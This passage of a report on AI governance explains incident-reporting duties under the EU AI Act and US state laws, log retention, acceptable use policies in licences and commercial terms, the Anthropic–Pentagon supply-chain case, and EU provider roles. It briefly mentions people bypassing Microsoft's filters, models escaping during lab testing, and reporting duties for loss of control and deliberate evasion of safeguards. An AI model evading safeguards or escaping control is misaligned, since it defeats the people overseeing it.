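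The date for Article 73 is misleading because the reporting duty is in force before the rules that determine which systems it covers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments published in July, left that article unchanged but postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

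The amended law also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those sections take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a hiring tool this year and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to report under Article 73. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

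The dates for the rules on general-purpose models have not changed. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy research group FPF, confirms that developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties already apply to newer models, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Signatories to the code must update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it and keep their records for at least five years.

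The American state laws cover much rarer events. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California requires reports of unauthorised tampering, catastrophic risks that materialise, loss of control and deliberate evasion of safeguards. A California Assembly analysis of the bill defined catastrophic as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. New York requires reports within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

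The federal duty on child sexual abuse material, in section 2258A of the US criminal code, is older and applies to far more companies. A provider that learns of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and since 2024 has had to preserve the contents of its report for a year. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material. It covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, which seems to include inference hosts, although Congress wrote the definition long before such hosts existed. An app builder that finds such material shouldn't assume that its host has reported it.

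The password attack would probably trigger none of these deadlines, because a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system and 3,000 failed guesses are not a catastrophe. If the attacker got in and did serious damage, the model's developer might have five days to report under the EU code, but it would first have to learn that its model was involved. In practice, that depends on the app builder or the host telling it.

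### Duties without the records to meet them

That dependence is greatest for open-weight models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* asks signatories to report the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. A publisher whose model runs on someone else's machines has none of this information. The code allows for this by asking signatories to report to the best of their knowledge and requiring them to note what they don't yet have. A publisher can therefore comply with a report that leaves out most of these facts, while the host, which has them, has no duty under the code to supply them.

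The EU and state deadlines also usually start only when a company learns of the incident or of its model's role in it. A company that looks less carefully may therefore report less, and the publisher of an open-weight model may never learn enough to trigger a deadline. The code's commitment to search public sources helps a little, but those searches will miss incidents that victims don't make public.

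Under Article 73, an app builder's reporting deadline can start when a business customer notices an incident. Article 26 will require such customers to tell the provider immediately, but it has been postponed. Until the provider has told the authorities, Article 73 also forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. An app builder can hold back its own updates, but it can't stop a host from replacing the model unless the host has agreed to keep the old version available.

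The 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data. This power mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, along with very large online platforms and search engines. It generally doesn't cover a small app built on another company's model, and a retention order can't recover text that a host has already deleted.

All the reports in the table go to authorities. None of these rules requires a publisher to warn hosts, or a host to warn app builders, when it files one. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so a host can't count on getting them through a records request. Companies that want warnings from each other have to arrange them privately.

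The break-in at Hugging Face was unusually easy to report because OpenAI had both trained and run the models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026). They argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. The code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, like those OpenAI was testing, but the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the market.

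*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what each company changed afterwards. The Commission had to ask the companies because they hold the records. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to check such answers itself. If an attacker had run an open-weight model on a rented server, the Commission would have had no developer with logs to question.

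### The privacy objection

Fuller logs expose more of what people type to more people. A log of the password attack would contain any password that worked. Thieves want such records, and courts can order companies to hand them over. If personal data leaks from a log, EU data-protection law normally gives the company responsible for the data 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the regulator. A company might reasonably decide that keeping no logs is safer.

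Storing text for a short time reduces the risk, because a thief gets only the last few weeks of it, but it can destroy evidence. If the website's owner notices the attack after 45 days, a host that deletes text after 30 days will have deleted the relevant text. App builders should ask hosts to preserve the relevant records as soon as they suspect an incident, which is easy with a request identifier and very difficult without one. Identifiers, versions, routing records and filter decisions reveal much less than text does, so companies can keep them longer.

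Companies can also set storage periods by risk. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping logs longer for agents used where incidents are more likely or more severe, even before one has occurred. For the coding assistant, a company could keep records of the password-testing tool for a year and delete ordinary conversations after a month. When an incident occurs, the report can include a redacted log.

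Another option is to store only flagged requests. The invented host's classifier flags about 10,180 requests a day, so over 30 days the host would store about 305,000 requests instead of 300 million. But the classifier misses 20 of the 200 harmful requests each day, and a flagged request may make little sense without the rest of the conversation. The host could also keep everything for three days and only flagged conversations after that. It would then hold roughly a tenth as much text as if it stored everything for 30 days, and it could recover the earlier part of a conversation if the flag came within three days.

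Separating the keys means that no single company can read everything. The host might store the text encrypted while the app builder holds the key, as in the system OpenAI was developing. The app builder can also use a second key, available to only a few of its staff, to encrypt the list that links scrambled identifiers to real names. Someone who breaks into the host then gets unreadable text, and an employee at the app builder without the second key sees conversations without names.

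An abusive app builder could refuse to hand over the key, or destroy it. The host can reduce that risk by keeping its own readable copy of the few exchanges its classifier flags as most serious, and telling customers about this in advance.

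## Writing the duties into licences and terms of service

A host has to keep its logs for a minimum time, and an app builder has to help trace an abusive user, only if the law requires it or the company has agreed to it. Companies take on most of the duties that the law doesn't impose through private documents, including the licence that comes with a model's weights, the terms of the host and the gateway, and the terms a person accepts when signing up for an app. Companies usually set out their rules against misuse in an acceptable use policy (AUP), which lists the uses they forbid. A company can add a flow-down clause, which requires its customers to impose the same rules on their own customers.

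### Following a ban on malware down the chain

Suppose a user asks the coding assistant to write a program that steals the passwords saved in strangers' browsers. This request is unlikely to have an innocent explanation, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), which compared 30 developers' policies, found that AUPs commonly forbid malware. The companies are therefore unlikely to disagree about whether this is misuse, but their documents can still fail to prevent it. The table shows how each document handles the ban when the assistant reaches an open-weight model through a gateway.

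| Document | Is the ban there? | Who agreed to it? | Who can notice a breach? | What can the wronged company do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive model licence, such as Apache 2.0 | No | Nobody | Nobody has to look | Nothing under the licence |
| Model licence with a built-in AUP, such as Llama's | Yes | The host, when it takes the weights | The host; the publisher sees no requests | End the host's licence |
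| Host's terms | Usually | The gateway | The host | Suspend the gateway, or one identity behind it |
| Gateway's terms | Usually, by reference to the model's terms | The app builder | The gateway, if it checks text or gets the host's flags | Suspend the app builder |
| App's terms | Only if the app builder included it | The user | The app builder | Close the user's account |

Each company normally has a contract only with its neighbours in the chain. The host can't hold the user to its terms, because the user accepted the app builder's terms and may never have heard of the host. A ban on malware, for example, therefore has to appear in every contract. If the app builder copied its terms from an online shop and they don't mention malware, the app builder has broken its promise to the gateway, but the user has broken no specific promise to the app builder. The app builder can probably still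 close the account, since most terms allow that, but it would have a harder time recovering its losses from the user.

A publisher may have written the ban, but its only direct remedy is against the host. Ending the host's licence would cut off every customer who uses the model there, and the host may have done nothing wrong. Threatening to end the licence is more useful, as it can make the host act against the gateway, which then has to act against the app builder.

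### What publishers put in their licences

Many publishers don't include a ban. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found an explicit licence for 85.0% but an acceptable use policy (AUP) for only 21.2%. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, covered 61.4%. The table gives the full breakdown; its last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

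| Arrangement | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence that includes an AUP | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma models, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Another licence without an AUP | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

The permissive group includes 96 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions on each model's page) mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Including it would raise the share of models with an acceptable use policy to 40.4%. They were probably right to exclude it, because someone could download a Qwen model, read everything that came with it and never learn that the policy exists.

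Downloads don't measure use, so these figures don't show what share of requests falls under an acceptable use policy. They do show that an app builder can't assume a popular model comes with rules. The researchers also counted safety-related words in the model cards and found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the count. The publisher's identity mattered much more, and Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba did for Qwen. Counting words is a crude measure because a card can mention a risk without reporting any test for it.

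### Whether an AUP binds anyone

An open-source licence is the copyright owner's permission for anyone to copy the work on certain conditions, and nobody has to sign anything to benefit. An acceptable use policy asks users to give something up, so Chae and colleagues argue that it binds users only if they agree to it or a court treats their conduct as agreement. Clicking "I accept" normally counts as agreement, but a link that people can ignore often doesn't. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an American appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller had linked at the bottom of its web pages.

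People also can't agree to a policy they have no reason to know about. This is a problem for Alibaba and for any modifier who uploads a changed model without the original terms, because the next person to download the model may see only the new page.

If publishers owned copyright in their weights, they could enforce a licence even against people who never agreed to it, because copying the weights outside its terms would be infringement. But copyright protects human authorship, and a training program computes the weights. Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the question.

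Whether a publisher owns copyright in its model's weights matters most when the model changes hands. Suppose Ana accepts Meta's licence, downloads a Llama model and posts a copy on another site, where Ben finds it. If Meta owns copyright in the weights, Ben needs Meta's permission, which requires him to follow its acceptable use policy. If it doesn't, Ben has no agreement with Meta, and Meta can pursue only Ana. Meta claimed copyright in March 2023, when it sent GitHub a notice about a program that downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights. GitHub removed the program, but no court ruled on the claim.

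Permissive licences may also make usage policies harder to enforce. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad, unconditional rights to use a work and sets conditions for passing it on. It doesn't expressly prohibit extra restrictions, but Chae and colleagues argue that such a wide grant leaves no legal room for them. If Alibaba tried to enforce its usage policy against someone who wrote malware with an Apache-licensed Qwen model, that person could reply that the licence allowed it. If Alibaba added restrictions to the licence, it could no longer call it open source under the Open Source Initiative's standard definition, which doesn't allow limits on fields of use.

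Licences with a built-in AUP avoid the conflict. Meta's licence for Llama incorporates its AUP, which forbids creating malware, so one document grants permission and limits it. Asking people to click to accept the terms before they download also provides notice and obtains consent, at least for the first person to download the weights. People who modify a model often keep the licence when they publish their own versions. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence, according to Klyman.

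Chae and colleagues want a version of Apache 2.0 for models, with an acceptable use policy attached as an exhibit and permissions that cover other rights as well as copyright. This would remove the conflict and make the rules easier to find. The licence still wouldn't bind Ben if copyright doesn't protect the weights and he never agreed to the terms.

They also accept that publishers would struggle to detect breaches and to sue people in other countries. But they argue that licences can work outside the courts too, because repositories can make people acknowledge the rules before downloading, take reports of misuse and remove models repeatedly linked to it. Klyman similarly argues in the essay version of *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that most users aren't bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. Both arguments are reasonable for honest companies,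 but they hardly apply to the person stealing browser passwords.

The better reason to build an acceptable use policy into a licence is that it gives the publisher leverage over commercial hosts, which are easy to find and have lawyers who read licences. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati research centre, forbade anyone to offer its Falcon 180B model through an API without separate permission. A less strict clause could allow hosting if the host runs the publisher's classifier, passes on safety warnings and keeps an emergency contact. Hosts might respond by promoting a rival model under Apache 2.0, so a publisher that wants wide adoption has a reason not to set such conditions.

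Strict AUPs can also obstruct safety research, because testing whether a model will write malware means asking it to. Klyman cites Longpre and colleagues, who found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for one. Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules would make researchers' legal position more certain, but that is true only if the rules include an exemption. A publisher that adds an AUP should therefore include one.

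### What the commercial terms require

Gateways and closed-model developers can get consent more easily, because their customers open accounts and accept terms. Their harder problem is how those terms divide responsibility when a customer's user breaks a rule.

OpenRouter's enterprise agreement, updated on 22 June 2026, puts nearly all the responsibility on the customer. The customer has to agree to each model's terms before using the model and is "solely responsible" for any violation. The customer also promises not to let any third party break those terms. The company selling the coding assistant would therefore be in breach if its user wrote the password stealer, even if the company didn't know. OpenRouter or the model's provider could suspend the company's access to the model "with or without notice", though OpenRouter promises reasonable efforts to warn customers in writing. OpenRouter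 could also end the whole agreement immediately, whereas a customer normally has 30 days to fix a material breach.

Other parts of the agreement are harder to apply. If a provider suspends a customer, the customer has to contact that provider to resolve the matter. This makes sense for a customer with its own key, but on the ordinary route the provider deals only with OpenRouter, so an app builder should ask OpenRouter to promise to forward its appeal to the provider.

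The agreement also defines a model's terms as those its "provider" discloses. For an open-weight model, that could mean the host's terms of service, the publisher's licence or both. OpenRouter adds that each provider has sole control over access to its model, which is true of a host's own service but not of a publisher whose weights anyone can download. It is safest for an app builder to assume it has to follow both documents.

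OpenRouter's terms also need to be clearer about resale. One section lets customers use the service to serve their own end customers, while another forbids them to let any third party use it. OpenRouter presumably means to allow finished products but forbid reselling access on its own. An app that lets its users choose any model and type anything they like is close to reselling access, so its builder should get written confirmation that it is allowed.

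Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers and their users to follow Anthropic's usage policy when using Claude. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, must promptly report a compromised account and can't resell the service without approval. It must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses Claude. This gives Anthropic a contractual basis for asking about facts that a classifier can't determine, such as whether a security firm has its client's permission for a test.

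Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the policy. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. Ending the contract for a breach normally takes 30 days' notice, so Anthropic would normally have to rely on suspension during an attack.

The terms also determine who pays if a victim sues. Suppose the company selling the coding assistant pays Anthropic $60,000 a year, and a hospital sues Anthropic for $5 million over malware that one of the assistant's users wrote with Claude. Liability for most claims between the two companies is capped at the last 12 months' fees, or $60,000. The cap doesn't apply to the company's promise to defend Anthropic against lawsuits over usage policy breaches by the assistant's users. If the hospital won, the company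 could owe the full $5 million, less any part that arose from Anthropic's own breach, fraud or unlawful conduct.

A promise of that size is worth little if the customer can't pay. A small company may go bankrupt long before paying $5 million, leaving the loss with Anthropic or the hospital. The clause still gives the customer a strong reason to check its own users. An app builder that signs it should find out whether its insurance covers misuse by users, and its own terms of service should make those users responsible to it.

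Google's terms extend furthest beyond its direct customer. Its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 30 July 2026, contains the storage and review rules for models such as Claude Fable. Customers accept it separately for each project, and it overrides any conflicting part of their main contract.

If a reseller sells one of these models to a customer who hasn't signed Google's own terms, the reseller's contract must impose equivalent obligations on that customer. It must also make Google a third-party beneficiary, so that Google can enforce those obligations without having signed the contract. Otherwise, Google would have to rely on the reseller to enforce them. The clause passes down only the duty to accept storage and review, so the reseller has to include other rules from Google's AUP, such as the ban on malware, separately. Other companies could enforce bans on misuse in the same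 way. For example, a host could require its gateways to give it direct rights against app builders, though the app builders would then face claims from a company they didn't choose.

Independent hosts also write their own bans. Klyman's list includes Together, which hosts other publishers' open-weight models and has also released its own. In April 2024 it put its use restrictions in a section of its terms of service headed "Your Responsibilities". A host's terms apply whatever licence the model has. If a user writes malware with an Apache-licensed model on such a host, the publisher has no claim, but the host can suspend the account. For most open-weight models, the host's terms are therefore the first document in the chain that can contain an enforceable ban.

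An app's users may have to follow many sets of rules at once. Zed, which makes a code editor, lists seven outside companies in its *Acceptable Use Policies* (2026): Anthropic, GitHub, Google, OpenAI, OpenRouter, Vercel and xAI. Their policies apply alongside Zed's own terms, whether Zed supplies the service or users connect their own accounts, and any of the companies can change its policy later.

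A user who connects an OpenAI account accepted OpenAI's terms when opening it. A user who relies on Zed's account may have a contract only with Zed, so OpenAI's rules bind that user only if Zed's terms include them and the user accepted Zed's terms. The list of seven policies gives users some notice, but few people will open them all. Choosing OpenRouter also adds the terms of whichever host and model handle the request.

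Those policies also differ in what they ban. Klyman counted 127 kinds of forbidden use across the 30 developers. Anthropic's policy had 69, and the policy of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Only 9 of the 30 mentioned political content and 8 mentioned medical advice, so the same question about a rash could break the rules for one model and not for another. The counts date from April 2024 and depend on wording, since a policy that bans all illegal activity covers many uses it doesn't list.

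An app builder whose gateway switches between models has to satisfy every policy that might apply. One practical solution is to choose the models in advance, combine their bans into a single plain-language list and require users to accept it at sign-up. The list will sometimes be stricter than a particular model's policy requires, but the alternative is to tell users that what they may ask depends on which model the gateway picks at that moment.

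### The record of enforcement

Companies used to disclose little about how they enforced these policies. Klyman reported that all ten leading developers Stanford researchers assessed for their 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index published their policies, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Those figures are now old, and closed-model companies have since published many examples of bans.

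In one of those examples, which closely matches the malware case, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned the account of someone who had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies since February 2024, when it began publishing such cases. The companies choose which cases to publish, so these reports show that they catch some abusers but not what share they catch or how often they ban innocent customers.

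A company can ban a customer without suing, because it controls the service. In a ban, the contract mainly protects the company from a claim by the banned customer. A company that does go to court may rely on laws other than contract law. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, alleging that they had used stolen keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service and had helped others bypass its filters. Its claims included violations of laws against hacking, racketeering and evading copyright protections. The terms of service were less useful in that case, because the stolen keys belonged to honest customers.

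Publishers of open-weight models have no service to withdraw when someone breaks the licence. Klyman wrote in 2024 that nobody had tested the legality of enforcing Responsible AI Licenses, which restrict how a model may be used, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the military, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and against its acceptable use policy. Meta had press evidence of a breach but no account to close, and suing military researchers in China was hardly a realistic option.

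Klyman warns that enforcing an acceptable use policy thoroughly requires a company to monitor its users closely, which threatens their privacy, and may lead it to refuse more harmless requests. An app builder should therefore ask a host or developer how many accounts it bans and how it handles appeals.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Public acceptable use policies don't always match the contracts that large customers sign. Klyman suggested in 2024 that developers might negotiate separate terms with weapons makers. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026, those two bans led to a court case about whether a supplier's control over its model is itself a danger.

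Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he declared that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

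The Pentagon's reasons apply to most closed models. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch.

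On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that Congress was aiming at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that no bad motive was necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the kill-switch argument, since Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and the Pentagon couldn't be expected to keep using old ones.

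Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive acts. In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. Kappler (2026), in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, similarly objects that the ruling confuses transparent licence terms with hostile acts. Kappler works for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

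The dissent has the better argument about what an acceptable use policy is. A supplier that publishes its restrictions, and refuses in advance to drop them, isn't tampering with anything. The majority has a stronger point about dependence, because an army that builds its systems on Claude would be in trouble if Anthropic withdrew it midway through an operation, whatever the reason. But the government's own conduct weakened that point. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that the administration was looking for ways to adopt Anthropic's Mythos while defending the exclusion.

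Anthropic won a parallel case in California, where on 27 August a federal judge set aside a separate designation under a narrower law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. The appeals court said it did not dispute that court's reading of the narrower law, but was not bound by the decision in its own review under the 2018 Act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

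The ruling concerns one procurement law and a court's deference to the military on national security. It doesn't stop a host from enforcing its AUP against an ordinary app builder. But it may make suppliers more cautious with government customers and their contractors, because a question about how a customer used the model became evidence against the company that asked. A supplier could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance when it may ask, who will answer and what notice it must give before suspending access. Such an agreement wouldn't have resolved this dispute, because the Pentagon objected to the restrictions themselves.

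A government that wants a model no supplier can switch off could run an open-weight model on its own machines. It would still depend on the publisher for newer versions, and it would have to check for itself whether its staff were using the model lawfully.

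## What the law requires of each party

Unlike a licence or a set of terms, a law can bind a company that never agreed to it. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have placed most safety duties on model developers and the companies that sell the finished products, and very few on the hosts and gateways between them. Several of the most demanding duties don't apply yet.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

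The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system people can use, like a chatbot. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current definitions. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

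In the coding assistant example, the publisher is the provider of the model and the app builder is the provider of the system. A software firm whose staff use the assistant is a deployer, but a student who uses it for a hobby is not. The publisher and the app builder have these roles wherever they are based, as long as they supply the EU market.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

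The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities, give app builders the information they need to use it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

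A system provider's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. The company selling the coding assistant has to tell people they are dealing with an AI and mark generated content so that software can recognise it. If it sold a tool for choosing job applicants, the tool would be high-risk, and the company would need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and a formal assessment before sale. The employer using that tool would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

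The table shows which duties apply now that the European Union has amended the timetable.

| Duty | Who has it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright and systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models | Model provider | In force for models released since 2 August 2025; others have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI, and marking generated content | System provider | In force since 2 August 2026; systems already on sale by then had until 2 December to add marks |
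| Ban on AI for sexual images of real people without consent, and for child sexual abuse material | System provider and deployer | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, and cooperation between companies under Article 25 | System provider, deployer and suppliers | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts | The same | From 2 August 2028 |

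### The new ban on sexual images

The ban that began this week is the Act's most specific rule about misuse. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and from which the images are a foreseeable and repeatable result, obtainable without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them. The European Union lists training data cleaning, trained-in refusals, classifiers and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide for education companies.

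An app builder that puts an open-weight image model into a product therefore has to supply the safeguards itself if the publisher left them out. The publisher's position is less clear. The ban covers systems, and weights alone are only a model, but under the amendments' explanatory text, corrective measures should take account of a provider's release strategy, "such as open-source releases". A publisher that packages its weights with a program for making images has probably supplied a system. If its only safeguard is a filter that anyone can switch off in the settings, the publisher would struggle to argue that misuse requires significant technical modification.

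### Duties between companies under Article 25

According to the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a company becomes the provider of a system that somebody else built if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a staffing agency that set up the coding assistant to score programmers applying for jobs would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties.

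The company that sold the assistant would stop being the provider of that version but would have to help the agency by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving it access for testing. The company would not have these duties if it had clearly specified in advance that customers may not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Most app builders will probably add that restriction to their terms, and a customer that ignores it would then have the duties of a provider but no right to the information.

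Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This is the clearest duty that the Act gives to inference hosts and gateways, because both supply services that a hiring tool might use. An app builder could use the agreement to obtain the model version and filter records that an investigation would need.

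MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, a report on the negotiations, described the changes as extending cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and making breaches punishable. The final amendments made breaches of Article 25's cooperation and agreement duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Both sides must make the written agreement, so an app builder could be at fault as well as its supplier.

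The publisher of an open-weight model will find the written agreement hard to make. The exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. If 400 companies build hiring tools on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI would apparently need a written agreement with each of them, though it may not know that any of them exist. The practical solution is to post a standard agreement on the download page, which a company can accept when it starts building a high-risk system. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, which could cover this case. Until then, a company planning a hiring tool should choose a model only after asking the publisher what it is willing to sign.

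### The exemption for open-source models

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains a separate exemption for model providers. It applies if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for app builders, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training data summary.

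A publisher can lose the exemption by making money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that this includes charging for commercial use and collecting personal data in return for access, unless the publisher uses the data strictly for security. For example, a publisher that gates its model on Hugging Face receives each applicant's email address. It should keep the exemption if it uses the addresses only to control access for security reasons, but it may lose the exemption if its sales team writes to the applicants.

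Restrictive licences can also disqualify a model from the exemption. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that limit use to research or cap the number of users, but allow narrow, proportionate restrictions aimed at serious safety risks. A publisher could therefore probably forbid malware in its licence and keep the exemption. A long acceptable use policy that also covers lawful but unwelcome content would be riskier.

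Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, attributes the lighter treatment of open models to loss of control, since a publisher can't supervise weights it has given away. That would be a good reason to excuse a publisher from monitoring, but a poor one to excuse it from writing documents, which it could finish before the release. The European Commission's *Recital 104* treats an open model as already transparent, which better explains the exemption. But public weights don't reveal what a publisher tested or which failures it found. Article 53 gives an app builder that uses an exempt model no right to learn either, so the builder has to do its own testing.

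The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A publisher that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have every duty, including reducing risks from the model's use, even if it released the model under the MIT licence. It would have to do nearly all of that before release.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often train an open-weight model further, but the Commission counts only some of them as model providers under the Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company becomes a provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes a change is significant if the further training took more than a third as much computing as the original training.

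Suppose a publisher trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total was 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier would reach one third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, after training on 5 trillion tokens.

| Further training | Tokens | Operations | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
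| Removing the model's refusals | 5 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | No, by a factor of 1,000,000 |
| Adapting it to the coding assistant's customers | 2 billion | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | No, by a factor of 2,500 |
| Large project on a whole industry's documents | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | No, by a factor of 50 |
| Near-complete retraining | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the publisher used and can't estimate it, a fixed number replaces the original total. The threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model. The third project in the table would then exceed the threshold. A publisher that discloses its computing therefore spares its larger modifiers a legal duty, and a modifier should ask for the figure before it starts.

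The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as support for innovation, and explains that a modifier who crosses it has to document only the modification. The rule is easy to apply, and a small company that adapts a model to its own documents shouldn't have to report on training it didn't do. But the amount of computing used is a bad measure of danger. The smallest project in the table does the most harm to safety, yet it falls below the threshold by a factor of a million. The Commission could still argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, since the one-third test is only indicative. Without such a decision, someone who strips the safeguards from a model and republishes it has no duties as a model provider.

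### Where hosts, repositories and gateways fall

The Act has no specific role for hosts, repositories or gateways, and its existing roles fit them poorly. A distributor makes an AI system available, so a company that offers only a model isn't covered by the definition. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. If a host sells access to a model that its publisher has already released there, the publisher remains the provider. The Commission's guidelines similarly treat a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider.

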